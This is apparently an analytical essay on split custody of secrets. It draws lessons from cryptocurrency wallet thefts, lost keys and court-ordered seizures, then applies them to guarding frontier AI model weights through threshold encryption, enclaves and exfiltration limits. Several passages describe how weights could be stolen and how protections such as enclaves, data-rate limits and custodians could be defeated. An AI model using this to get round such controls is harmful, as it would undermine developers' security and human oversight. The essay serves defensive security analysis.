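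Fireblocks told the affected companies about the flaws before announcing them publicly. Coinbase, Zengo and Binance had all updated their wallets by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fireblocks researchers uncover BitForge vulnerability impacting multiple crypto wallets* (2023). Zengo's chief technology officer said that no customer funds were affected. Fireblocks had a commercial interest in the publicity, because it competes with these companies and said its own methods were safe. But its competitors' repairs are good evidence that the flaws were real.

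A flaw in the Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin keys offline, appears to have led to thefts. Irwin Mitchell's *Coinkite Coldcard exploit* (2026), another law firm's account, reports that attacks on July 30, 2026, took an estimated 1,816 bitcoin from thousands of addresses. Some versions of the device's software had generated recovery seeds with too little randomness, so the attackers could apparently work out the private keys without touching a device. Tor's directory authorities had a similar problem with Debian's software in 2008.

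Multisignature would protect against such a flaw only if the keys came from different sources. If a company generated all three keys for a 2-of-3 wallet on affected devices, an attacker could work out all three, even if the devices were in vaults on three continents. If the devices came from three makers, the attacker would have one key and still need another.

### Keys that nobody could recover

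StakeHound, a Swiss company, gave customers a token they could trade while their ether was locked in staking, the system that secures Ethereum. In 2021 it announced that it might have lost access to 38,178 ether, which The Defiant's *Stakehound accuses Fireblocks of losing $74M of ETH* valued at $74.4 million. Using the withdrawal key required three of its four shares, but two had become unusable.

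StakeHound blamed Fireblocks, whose research team had helped create the shares in December 2020, and sued it in Tel Aviv. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Staking company serves Fireblocks with a lawsuit over private keys*, StakeHound accused Fireblocks of creating its keys outside a production environment, leaving the keys needed to decrypt its two shares out of the backup, and then losing them. Fireblocks replied that it had created the shares at StakeHound's request, outside its platform and usual backup procedures. It said a scheduled disaster recovery drill had revealed the problem.

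The two companies disagreed about who was responsible, but both said the shares were outside Fireblocks' normal system, which probably matters more than the threshold. A 3-of-4 scheme can survive the loss of one share, but one organization's mistake affected two. A 2-of-4 scheme would have survived that mistake, though any two holders could then have taken the money.

A third company, Coincover, stored the backup. According to ForkLog's *Lawsuit filed against Fireblocks over alleged loss of 38,178 ETH*, StakeHound claimed that Coincover had received incorrect data and could not check it because of a confidentiality agreement. The drill found the fault too late to repair it. If the companies had used the backup to make a test signature before any customer deposited ether, they could have found the error in time to create a new key.

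Prime Trust, a custody company in Nevada, lost access to a wallet. It created the wallet in March 2018 and set it up to require several signatures from people with handheld devices, according to Unlock Blockchain. The recovery phrases were engraved on steel plates. Prime Trust became a customer of Fireblocks in 2019 and began moving its customers' assets to new wallets.

In January 2021 Prime Trust started giving customers addresses for its old wallets again, according to Fortune's (2023) account of a petition by Nevada's regulator. Sources disagree about why. Fireblocks' *Prime Trust petition holding statement* cites the petition as evidence that new managers had decided to do this, while Unlock Blockchain reports that the company did not realize the move was incomplete. When a customer asked to withdraw a large amount of ether in December 2021, Prime Trust discovered that it no longer had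 the steel plates and could not open the wallet.

Prime Trust bought more ether to keep paying its customers. 404 Media's *'The Wallet Event'*, which quotes the company's bankruptcy filing, puts the cost at $76.4 million and says that Prime Trust did not tell customers or regulators for months. Nevada ordered the company to stop operating in June 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy that August. The ether and other assets in the wallet were then worth $38.9 million.

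Prime Trust could keep receiving deposits because sending coins to a wallet takes only its address. The blockchain showed the wallet's balance but not that nobody could spend it, so an auditor who checked only the balance would have missed the problem. Asking the company to send a small payment from the wallet would have revealed it.

### Reaching the signers through a court

In February 2022 thieves took more than $320 million from Wormhole, another bridge. Tai Mo Shan, a Cayman Islands company affiliated with the cryptocurrency firm Jump Crypto, replaced the missing ether and acquired the legal rights to the stolen assets. In January 2023 the thieves deposited assets in vaults through Oasis, an application run by Oazo Apps, and borrowed against them.

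Only the thieves had the key to their wallet, but they had turned on an Oasis feature that let a program manage their vaults. Four of the twelve signers at Oasis, acting together, could change that program's settings, according to Blockworks Research's *Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter*. On the evening of February 16, a group of security researchers showed Oasis how it could use this power to recover the assets. Oasis said it had not known this was possible until then, according to FXStreet's *Crypto assets tied to $320 million Wormhole hack retrieved by Oasis* (2023).

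On February 21, at Tai Mo Shan's request, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oazo to take "all necessary steps" to seize the assets. *High Court orders ethical crypto hack* (2024) quotes the paragraph requiring Oazo to move them to an address controlled by Tai Mo Shan's lawyers. BlockSec, a security firm, used blockchain records to reconstruct what happened next. The Oasis signers added an outside address to their group and switched off a delay on changes. The program then moved the thieves' collateral and debt to a vault that Jump appeared to control. The assets reached the lawyers' wallet the same day.

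The court ordered one company to act, and that company was able to get four signatures. The court did not need the thieves' key or a separate order for each of the twelve signers. If an organization can tell its signers what to do, a court therefore needs to order only that organization, however many signers there are. CoinDesk (2023) reported Oasis's explanation that the signers had this access only to protect customers' assets in an attack. That may be true, but the court could use the same access for its own purpose.

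The case is much weaker evidence about holders who refuse. Oazo did not resist the order, and it later argued that its help entitled it to a $10 million reward that Wormhole had offered. It reached a confidential settlement with Tai Mo Shan over that claim in May 2023. No public judgment explains the order, and the published accounts leave out where the twelve signers lived. If nine of them had refused, the court could have punished the company but could not have produced the missing signature itself. The court might also have hesitated if the assets had belonged to an ordinary customer.

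Deciding who owned the assets took much longer than seizing them. Tai Mo Shan obtained a judgment against the unidentified thieves in New York in March 2024 and then asked the English court to enforce it. The judge allowed the company to notify the thieves by sending their wallets tokens that linked to the court papers, but ruled that notice given this way would have no legal effect in a country whose law forbade it (Pelling, 2024, *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Persons Unknown*). In July 2024 he released the assets to the company (Pelling, 2024, *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Oazo Apps Limited*). The thieves had never responded, and the process had taken about 17 months.

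In another English case, in January 2023, a judge ordered the exchange Huobi to transfer stolen assets to England, even though Huobi was already helping to keep the alleged fraudsters out of their accounts. Huobi neither agreed to the order nor opposed it. Mondaq's *English court orders crypto exchange to transfer assets into England and Wales* (2023) explains that the judge made the order because Huobi was based abroad and the court would have had no control over it if it stopped cooperating.

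### The Arbitrum council and the forum notice

A theft in April 2026 led to a similar recovery without a court order. Attackers exploited a bridge run by Kelp DAO to create unbacked tokens worth about $292 million, then borrowed ether against them. The bridge needed approval from only one verifier, so control was not divided. Some of the ether ended up on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum.

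Arbitrum has a twelve-member security council, and any nine members can change the network's software. On April 21 the council added a function that could move assets without the owner's key, used it to take 30,766 ether from the attackers' address, and then removed the function, in a single transaction. Travers Smith reports that law enforcement had given the council information or advice, and that one member described long debates about whether to act.

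The ether was safe from the thieves, but a participant in the forum discussion *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) pointed out that it was now clear that nine people had almost unlimited power over the network, and asked what would stop them from adding the function again for another purpose. The council could bypass the private key of anyone who kept ether on Arbitrum.

Lawyers soon tried to claim the money. Charles Gerstein represented people with unpaid American court judgments against North Korea, the country suspected of the theft. He served a notice, dated April 30, on Arbitrum DAO, an organization whose members make decisions by voting online, by posting it on Arbitrum's public forum (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*). A federal court in New York had authorized him to serve it this way. The notice prohibited the DAO from transferring the ether, which it treated as North Korean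 property, and warned that disobedience could be contempt of court.

In May a judge in that court changed the restriction so that members could vote to send the ether to Aave LLC, according to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. The freeze would also apply to Aave, so the company could not freely spend the ether. The change also gave the court a named company to deal with instead of a changing group of voters.

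The signing threshold affects how easily a court can freeze or seize assets. In a 9-of-12 group, a court could block every transaction by stopping four people from signing, but it would need nine signers to make one. Oasis had a 4-of-12 group, so a court needed four signers to take the assets and would have needed to stop nine to block a transaction.

Courts may also look beyond signers to software developers. In Tulip Trading, a company that said it could not access its bitcoin argued that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to help. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal decided the argument was serious enough to go to trial, without ruling on whether it was right. Travers Smith, a law firm that worked on the case, believes the answer depends on how much control the developers have. Bitcoin's developers would struggle to change the software to restore access against the community's wishes, whereas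 Arbitrum's council has shown that it can act in one transaction.

### Whether the countries mattered

Whether the keys were in different countries did not determine the outcome of any of these cases. The attackers in the Ronin and Bybit thefts reached their targets through computer networks, and the people who deceived Drift traveled to meet their victims. StakeHound and Fireblocks had connections to different countries, which affected where StakeHound sued, but distance did not cause the loss.

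Multichain is the closest case, because the whole system stopped after Chinese police detained one man. It shows the risk of concentrating control. If independent companies in several countries had run the servers under their own accounts, the Chinese police might have been unable to stop them all, but Multichain did not test that arrangement.

No government in this group of cases obtained some of the keys but failed to get the rest because they were abroad. No wallet became unusable because signers could not cross a border or because one country prohibited them from signing. The Huobi order shows that a judge worried about the limits of a court's power abroad, but Huobi was a single company and the case did not involve a divided key.

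### A record made up of failures

Public cases are a poor guide to how often split keys fail, because a wallet usually makes the news only when something goes wrong. If Axie DAO had withdrawn Sky Mavis's permission in December 2021, the attacker might have been stuck with four of the five keys needed. The threshold would then have prevented the theft, and Sky Mavis might have repaired its systems without telling anyone. There could be many such successes, but outsiders can't count them.

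Hacken, which sells security services, counted 67 cryptocurrency incidents in the second quarter of 2026, with losses of $764 million, and attributed 88 percent to operational failures. The thefts from Drift and Kelp alone would account for about three-quarters of the losses. Hacken's figures also don't include the number of organizations that had no incident, which is needed to calculate a rate. If 67 of 1,000 organizations had an incident, the rate for the quarter would be about 7 percent, but if 67 of 100,000 did, it would be less than 0.1 percent.

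Bridges also face different risks than custody companies do. A bridge has to approve withdrawals at any hour for strangers who meet its rules, so its keys are usually on connected machines. A custody company knows its customers and can call them before making a large payment. Ronin and Multichain are therefore weak evidence about a vault where staff approve a few transactions a week. But slower systems have failed too. Bybit lost money from a cold wallet, and Prime Trust failed even though it was a state-regulated custody company.

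The published explanations may also be biased, because most come from the companies involved, investigators they hired, or opponents in a lawsuit. Bybit's investigators traced the attack to a supplier, and StakeHound blamed a contractor. These findings may still be right, and Safe accepted the Bybit report, but few companies publish enough evidence for an outsider to check every step.

Thefts are still easier to find than lost keys, because stolen coins have to move on a public blockchain. Sky Mavis learned of its theft after six days, even without proper monitoring. Prime Trust's coins stayed where they were, and the regulator took public action about 18 months after the company discovered that it could not reach them.

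## How model weights differ from signing keys

The DNS root key, Tor's authority keys and wallet keys all produce signatures, which work only if a resolver, a Tor client or the bitcoin network accepts them. Model weights don't depend on such acceptance, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. In this respect they are more like the decryption key for the cryptologists' 2025 election, which kept votes secret rather than proving that something was genuine.

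| | DNS root key | Tor authority's signing key | Wallet key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief gains | Power to approve forged records | One of the five signatures a false list needs | The coins, or one of several signatures needed to spend them | The model |
| Remedy after theft | Replace the key | Replace the key | Move the coins before the thief does | None |
| How misuse shows | Victims receive the forgery | Victims receive the false list | The payment is on a public blockchain | It may never show |
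| Size | Fits on a smart card | A small file | 32 bytes for bitcoin | 2 terabytes (TB) for a trillion parameters at two bytes each |
| Normal use | About four times a year | Every hour | Every payment | Several hundred times for one answer |
| Known or likely attackers | States | States, and hackers looking for bandwidth | Criminals and North Korea | States, criminals and insiders |

### Copies that nobody can recall

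Replacing a stolen signing key can be slow, as the root key rollovers suggest, but the stolen copy eventually stops working. A wallet's owner can also move the coins to a new key if they act before the thief does.

Stolen weights keep working even if the developer trains a better model. The better model makes the stolen one less valuable commercially, but the thief's copy can still do everything it could before, including anything dangerous. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", citing news reports about a language model from Meta and another from the French company Mistral.

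For a wallet, theft and loss are about equally bad, because the money is gone either way. A developer that loses its only copy of a model can train it again, although this is expensive (RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra), but it cannot undo a leak. A threshold for weights should therefore lean further toward preventing theft than a threshold for a wallet. For systems that have to resist the most capable states, RAND recommends having no way to recover a lost key, even though losing the key would then mean losing the data for good.

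### Theft without visible victims

A thief can copy any of these secrets without leaving a trace. A thief who copies a signing key risks discovery later, when they have to show somebody a forgery or move coins on a public blockchain.

A thief who has stolen weights can use them in a private data center. According to RAND, the thief would still need only the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture might be possible to infer from the weights, and RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. At that price, generating a million words would cost less than $7.

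The two leaks RAND cites became public, but a government that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet. A developer would quickly notice if it could no longer load its model, but it might never learn that somebody else had a copy. The public record therefore probably understates theft of weights relative to loss. The record for cryptocurrency probably has the opposite bias, because thefts are easy to see and lost keys can stay hidden for months.

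Defenders therefore have to detect a theft before or during the copying. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has permission to use, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens the file. It adds that many experts think such traps don't work. Custodians could notice an improper request to decrypt the weights, but only if the thief needed their help.

### When size helps the defender

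The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage that holders of signing keys lack. In one of RAND's examples, researchers can run any program on a server that holds the weights, but the server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying 2 TB would take about 570 years, while copying a 32-byte bitcoin key would take less than a third of a second.

Current proposals rely heavily on this difference in size. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, proposes using hardware to limit how much data can leave any system with direct access to the weights. The draft acknowledges that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the system needs to send.

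The margin is smaller than it first appears. Models often work well with each parameter rounded to four bits, which would reduce a 2 TB file to 0.5 TB. Many models are also divided into specialized parts, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND's highest security level would allow at most 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network. A thief who could use that whole allowance would need ten months to take the four-bit copy. Several people would have to review each transfer, so the thief would need to fool or corrupt them too. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are effective and whether legitimate work could continue under them.

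### Sharing the file or sharing its key

Weights can be divided among custodians either by applying Shamir's method to the file itself or by encrypting the file and applying the method only to the encryption key.

A Shamir share is as large as the secret, so seven shares of a 2 TB file take up 14 TB. A modern encryption key has 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and seven shares of it take up 224 bytes. For a threshold of 5 of 7, the choices compare as follows:

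| | Shares of the weights | Shares of the encryption key |
|---|---|---|
| Total storage | 14 TB | 224 bytes, plus 2 TB for each encrypted copy |
| Shares to collect when rebuilding | 10 TB | 160 bytes |
| Data sent in one share refresh | 84 TB | 1,344 bytes |
| What four stolen shares reveal | Nothing | Nothing about the key |
| What happens if three shares are destroyed | The stored weights are gone | Every encrypted copy becomes unreadable |

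Splitting the file into secret shares means that no complete copy is stored, even in encrypted form. A thief with four shares learns nothing about the file, no matter how much computing power they have now or later. The thief also has to get 2 TB out of each of five places, so every custodian can use the same limits on outgoing data as the developer. But each custodian needs substantial storage equipment, and collecting five shares at 10 gigabits per second would take more than two hours.

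Sharing the key is far more practical. A custodian can keep a share on a smart card in a bank vault, as IANA's recovery key share holders do. But a thief could steal the encrypted weights today and collect the key shares over the next ten years, or wait for someone to break the encryption. The shares are also small enough to photograph or memorize.

The custodians can make a stolen encrypted copy of the weights unreadable by destroying their shares of its key, once the developer has encrypted its own copy with a new key. This works only if fewer than five of the old shares have leaked and nobody has kept the old key. An ordinary share refresh would not be enough, because it leaves the key unchanged. Once a copy has been decrypted, the custodians have no way to make it useless.

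A compromise is to encrypt the file and then use an error-correcting code to split it into seven pieces, any five of which restore it. Each piece would be 0.4 TB, or 2.8 TB in total, and each custodian would keep one piece along with a share of the key. A thief would have to steal a large amount of data from each of five custodians, and no single site would hold the whole encrypted file, though secrecy would still depend on the encryption.

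### The weights while the model is running

All these methods protect weights in storage, but a language model uses its weights each time it generates a token. Three words take about four tokens, so a 300-word answer uses the weights about 400 times. The root key normally signs about 36 lists of keys a year, so it would take about eleven years to sign 400.

No group of people could approve each use of the weights, only their decryption on a particular machine. The machine's chips then need the decrypted weights to do their calculations. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that on an ordinary server the weights are unencrypted in memory and on the connections between components. Someone who controls the operating system or has physical access can read them. A service with many users needs the weights decrypted on many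 machines.

There may be other decrypted copies. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Splitting a key among seven countries does not protect against the theft of one of those laptops.

Threshold signatures solve this problem for signing keys because the holders never assemble the key. For weights, the two possible substitutes are at very different stages of development.

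#### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer designed so that even the computer's operator cannot read its contents. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and signs a report identifying the loaded software. Custodians could check this report and release their shares only to an enclave running a program they had approved. RAND says that to protect the weights, the program must output only the model's answers, never the weights or the key.

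Enclaves are now fast enough for everyday use. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a slowdown of 4 to 8 percent on Nvidia's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai tested the newer B200 on a server with eight chips. They found a slowdown of about 1 to 3 percent when they configured the software well and 30 to 40 percent when they didn't, while training slowed by 10 to 13 percent. They did not test whether the protection works.

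Physical attacks are the main weakness of enclaves. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Both work because the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Fixing this would require changes to the processor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers gave up resistance to physical attacks for speed and larger protected memories. Nvidia's newest enclaves depend partly on the processor's enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that the commercial security claims for these enclaves exclude physical attacks.

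*TEE Anchor* notes that a well-guarded data center makes these attacks harder. That helps against an outside thief, but custodians in other countries are meant partly to protect against the operator and its government, who control the guards. If soldiers took over the building, they could install the device themselves.

Someone could also bypass the custodians through the chipmaker. Custodians check that an enclave is genuine by tracing its report to a key from the manufacturer, so that key is also a trust root. Intel and Nvidia, whose products Asad and Grunseid tested, are American companies. If a court or intelligence agency could make them approve false reports or altered firmware, custodians in seven countries might send their shares to a machine that leaked the weights.

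#### Computation on shares

The other substitute is to run the model on shares, without assembling the weights. Several servers each hold one share of every parameter. They can add secret numbers on their own, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, as signers do in threshold ECDSA. A large model performs billions of multiplications for each word. Most existing systems use this technique to hide a customer's question from the company running the model, but it can also hide the weights from the servers.

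It is still much too slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the PUMA system was the first to run a model with 7 billion parameters this way. PUMA used three servers, relied on all of them to follow the rules, and needed about five minutes per token. At that speed a 300-word answer would take 33 hours, and a trillion-parameter model is more than 140 times larger. Another system, BumbleBee, took about eight minutes per token for a model of the same size as PUMA's, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

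Newer work has improved the speed, but mostly on small models. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the time needed to run BERT-large, an old language model with only a few hundred million parameters, by 25.7 percent compared with an earlier two-server system. Its estimate for long-distance connections assumed a network delay of 4 milliseconds, but a message between continents usually takes tens of milliseconds.

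Adding custodians slows the computation further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four more than doubled the time for one small network and nearly quadrupled it for another, even before counting any delay between sites. Of the two methods, only enclaves could therefore protect a frontier model in everyday use today, although they leave a complete copy of the weights inside each machine.

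### What attackers would spend

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights. It sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and defined a security level for each. In 2024 RAND considered the top level, SL5, impossible to achieve. In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

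The draft SL5 standard is meant to make SL5 security available by 2028 or 2029. It describes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to want models that can automate AI research, because such models could help their owner build better ones.

Wallets can be worth a great deal too. The Bybit theft brought in about $1.5 billion, more than the reported cost of training GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra combined. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so the theft would have paid for about two to four years of them. The DNS root key and Tor's authority keys have no market price, but they are valuable to a state for surveillance or disruption.

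RAND's estimates for attacks on people are the most worrying for custodians. The experts gave attackers in the top class more than an 80 percent chance of succeeding with either bribery or extortion, and well-organized criminals a 60 to 80 percent chance. These are rough averages of opinion about a typical technology company with only basic security, so trained custodians should do better.

A 3-of-5 scheme protects a secret better than a single custodian only if an attacker has less than a 50 percent chance of corrupting each custodian, assuming those chances are equal and independent. If the chance is 80 percent, the attacker has a 94 percent chance of getting enough shares, while at 20 percent the overall chance drops to about 6 percent. Against a state willing to spend $1 billion, a designer would have to make each custodian hard to corrupt before the threshold reduced the risk.

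Some measures in the SL5 draft would be difficult to combine with custodians abroad. The draft requires each isolated system that handles weights to stay within a single facility, and it leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens. But it also requires two people, who could be in different countries, to approve sensitive operations on weights, and it suggests enforcing this by splitting a secret between them.

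RAND also mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign government. It warns that developers will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Custodians abroad are most useful there, because ordinary security measures leave everything within one government's reach.

Guarding the weights does not block every way of obtaining the model's capabilities. According to a later RAND report, the techniques behind a model are much harder to contain than the weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A state that obtained those techniques and had enough computing power might train a similar model without involving any custodian.

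### The case against using the precedents

Signing keys are small, rarely leave their devices and can usually be replaced, while weights are huge, in constant use and impossible to recall. A skeptic could argue that these differences leave little to learn from the three precedents, and that a clean record at the DNS root is no evidence that custodians could protect a model. This objection is stronger for some properties than for others.

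The difference in reversibility between weights and keys applies to the DNS root and Tor, but much less to cryptocurrency wallets. Cryptocurrency companies have dealt with permanent losses for years. Precautions such as delays and independent checks of what signers are approving might have prevented some of those losses, and they don't depend on being able to replace a key. IANA's emergency rules, however, would be a poor model for weights. They let staff drill open the officers' boxes, which is tolerable because a misused root key can be replaced. For weights, the same rule would let the operator cause permanent harm without the custodians' involvement.

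The skeptic is mostly right about detection, because a model running in a private data center has no equivalent of Tor's public votes or the public blockchain. Custodians could still use witnesses, cameras and published logs, as root key ceremonies do, to record each use of the key where it happens. These records would reveal an improper decryption during a ceremony, but not the theft of weights from a machine already running the model.

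The size of the weights matters much less if the custodians hold only shares of the key that encrypts them. IANA's recovery key shares are then a closer match than the root key, because they are also parts of a key that encrypts data stored elsewhere. In both cases, the shares give custodians no control over a copy that is already in use.

A comparison of how often keys and weights are used should count activations of the hardware, not individual signatures or queries. Three crypto officers activate an HSM that contains the whole root key, and custodians could similarly activate an enclave that then answers millions of queries. RAND recommends developing HSM-like devices that could run a model but never output its weights, an idea based partly on how companies protect the root keys for website certificates. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device, and the SL5 draft still lists the availability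 of suitable chips as an open question. The root key's HSM goes back into a safe after a few hours, while a machine serving a model may run for months, which gives an attacker far more time.

North Korea's hackers defeated the thresholds at Ronin and apparently at Bybit by deceiving people rather than breaking cryptography, and attackers seeking model weights could try the same on custodians. But there is no public case in any of the three systems of a government trying to force custodians in several countries to give up their shares, which is the main threat that international custody is supposed to address.

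## A split-custody arrangement for model weights, worked through

No laboratory or government is known to have divided control of a frontier model's weights among custodians in several countries. A few published plans include the idea, but most give it only a few lines.

### Existing proposals

The most specific plan is the international project that Forethought outlined in January 2026. It names nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decryption would require six of the nine. Forethought mentions Shamir's method as one way to do this. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

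If each founder held one share, any four could block decryption. The United States would need five partners to decrypt. The five English-speaking members, which already share intelligence, would be one share short of the threshold but could block the others.

The shares don't quite match the plan's voting rules. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and deployment decisions would need two-thirds of both the votes and the founders, so the other founders couldn't approve a deployment without US support. But six of them could combine their shares to decrypt the weights and run the model without that support, if they had a copy of the encrypted file and the machines to run it.

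The plan developed from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which studies how governments shared control of a satellite network from 1964. The paper doesn't propose dividing weights, and it leaves open whether any technical mechanism could hold members to their commitments once one of them had gained a decisive advantage. At Intelsat, the United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and important decisions required its votes plus another 12.5 percent. If the members had held shares of a key in the same proportions, the United States could alone have blocked every use of the key.

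Other proposals divide control differently. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a central or multilateral body issue the keys to encrypted weights, and also mentions decryption by several parties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes splitting a running model between one data center that holds most of the weights and an internationally monitored one that holds a small but crucial part, such as a single layer. Both sites would have to take part in every answer. This split is meant to reduce how much computing inspectors have to watch. It protects the weights' secrecy less well than Shamir's method, because each site can read its own part and might be able to train a substitute for a missing layer.

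*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers transferring whole models to licensed organizations in each participating country. Any one of those countries could then use the weights without the others. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of countries that have AI expertise but can't match the United States or China on their own. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. Split custody would be pointless after an open release, and would do little if every licensee received a full copy.

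The nearest real example is a trial described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Anthropic supplied a model, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions and the code to test the model on them. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, put both into a secure enclave so that the institute couldn't see the weights and Anthropic couldn't see the questions. The test took less than two hours once everything was loaded. The trial showed that a company and a government could jointly control one use of a model, but Anthropic kept its weights and didn't need the institute's permission to use them elsewhere.

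A reader in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multinational project to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Forethought accepts that more participants could make security harder. Custodians who hold only shares of a key add less to this risk than partners who work with the weights, because custodians never need to see the model.

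### Making and delivering the shares

The rest of this section follows an invented arrangement. A developer in country A has just finished training a model. There are seven custodians, one in each of countries A to G, and any five of them together can decrypt the weights. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 32-byte file key. The custodians control a second key, the custody key, which decrypts the file key.

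The custodians generate the custody key jointly, as some cryptocurrency wallets do, so nobody ever has all of it. In the earlier wallet example, three holders made a private key of 7, with shares of 10, 2 and 5 and a public key of 7·G. Any two of them can unlock a file key as follows, again using arithmetic modulo 11:

1. The developer picks a random number, 4, and stores 4·G beside the encrypted weights.
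2. The developer multiplies the public key by 4. This gives 28·G, or 6·G, which the developer uses to lock the file key. The developer then erases the 4, the 6·G and the unlocked file key.
3. To unlock the file key later, the first two holders each multiply 4·G by their own share. They get 40·G, or 7·G, and 8·G.
4. They combine these results with the same weights as before, 2 and −1. This gives 14·G − 8·G, which is 6·G again.

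The holders have unlocked the file key without assembling the private key. The result is useless for any other model, because the developer would lock that model's file key with a different random number. With seven custodians and a threshold of five, the steps are the same but the numbers are far larger. (A powerful quantum computer could break this kind of lock, so an arrangement meant to last for decades would need a newer one.)

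IANA creates the DNS root key whole, in one HSM, so the host country could seize it from the first day. Custodians can avoid this for the custody key by generating it jointly, but they can't do the same for the weights. The developer has unencrypted weights throughout training, and the custodians' key shares don't protect the weights until every unencrypted copy is gone. Custodians can watch staff wipe the disks, but they can't prove that nobody made a copy earlier.

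Each custodian's HSM creates its own share, so no courier has to carry one. IANA, by contrast, must abandon a new root key if anyone loses track of a copy in transit. The custodians must still meet once to compare the fingerprints of their devices' public keys, because an impostor who joined the exchange would receive a genuine share.

The custodians should decrypt a harmless test file before the developer erases anything. Two rounds are enough to test every share if the first five custodians take part in one and the last five in the other. StakeHound and its contractors found their faulty backup only after customers had deposited money.

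### Approving a request

When the developer wants to run the model, it sends all seven custodians a request specifying the encrypted file, the program that will use it, the machines it will run on and an end date. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues bars direct connections between the isolated networks that handle weights at different facilities, so the developer would make a separate request for each facility and could move the encrypted file to it on a disk.

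The custodians can restrict their approval to particular hardware. Each machine has an enclave with its own key pair, and the custodians encrypt their results with the public keys of the approved machines, so only those machines can unlock the file key.

If each approval lasted 90 days, custodians would handle about four requests a year for each facility, much like the officers at root key ceremonies. But unlike IANA's signatures, which expire wherever they are, decrypted weights disappear only if the machine erases them. Enforcing the end date therefore depends on the approved program erasing the weights, and on nobody having broken into the enclave.

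The custodians also need to know what they are approving. Each should build the program from its source code and compare its hash with the one in the request. The device they use for this should come from a different supplier than the system that delivered the request. Verisign reads its hash aloud for a similar reason, while Bybit's signers all relied on one web page and approved a theft. People who understand the code must also review it.

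A waiting period of three days, like the one for changes to Liquid's approved addresses, would give one careful custodian time to warn the others. That custodian couldn't stop the request alone, because with a threshold of five, three of the seven must refuse.

### Replacing a lost share or a custodian

If one custodian loses a share, the other six can still supply the five required. If a second share is lost, all five remaining custodians must take part every time, and a third loss makes the encrypted weights unreadable. IANA waits until more than one recovery share is missing before it plans a new set, but here the custodians should plan one after the first loss.

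A lost share may have been stolen, so the six remaining custodians should refresh their shares and erase the old ones. Until a seventh custodian joins, two refusals are enough to block a request.

To replace a custodian, five current custodians each split their own share into seven pieces, any five of which can rebuild it, and give one piece to each member of the new group. Each member then combines the five pieces they receive into one new share. The custody key stays the same, so nobody has to encrypt the weights again. IANA's recovery share holders instead pass the same card to their successors, so a copy kept by an earlier holder would still work.

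*Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths* (2026) avoids this procedure by making a separate sealed copy of the secret for every group that is allowed to open it. There are 21 ways to choose five custodians from seven, so this arrangement would need 21 sealed copies. When a custodian leaves and destroys their credential, the 15 copies that depend on it stop working and the other six still work, so nobody has to issue new shares. But adding a successor would take 15 new copies, and someone would have to open the secret to make them. The number of copies also grows quickly, and a group of 20 with a threshold of 11 would need 167,960.

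The successor's country also matters. When an American took over a Canadian's recovery share for the DNS root, the number of countries needed to reach the threshold fell from five to four.

### A court order and an emergency

If a court in country B orders the custodian there to hand over a share, the court gets one of the five shares it needs. If the custodian can warn the others, they can refresh their shares and make the seized one useless. The order might forbid a warning, so the arrangement could require each custodian to confirm every month that they still control their share, and treat a missed confirmation as a loss of the share. Each country's law would determine whether a custodian under such an order could stay silent.

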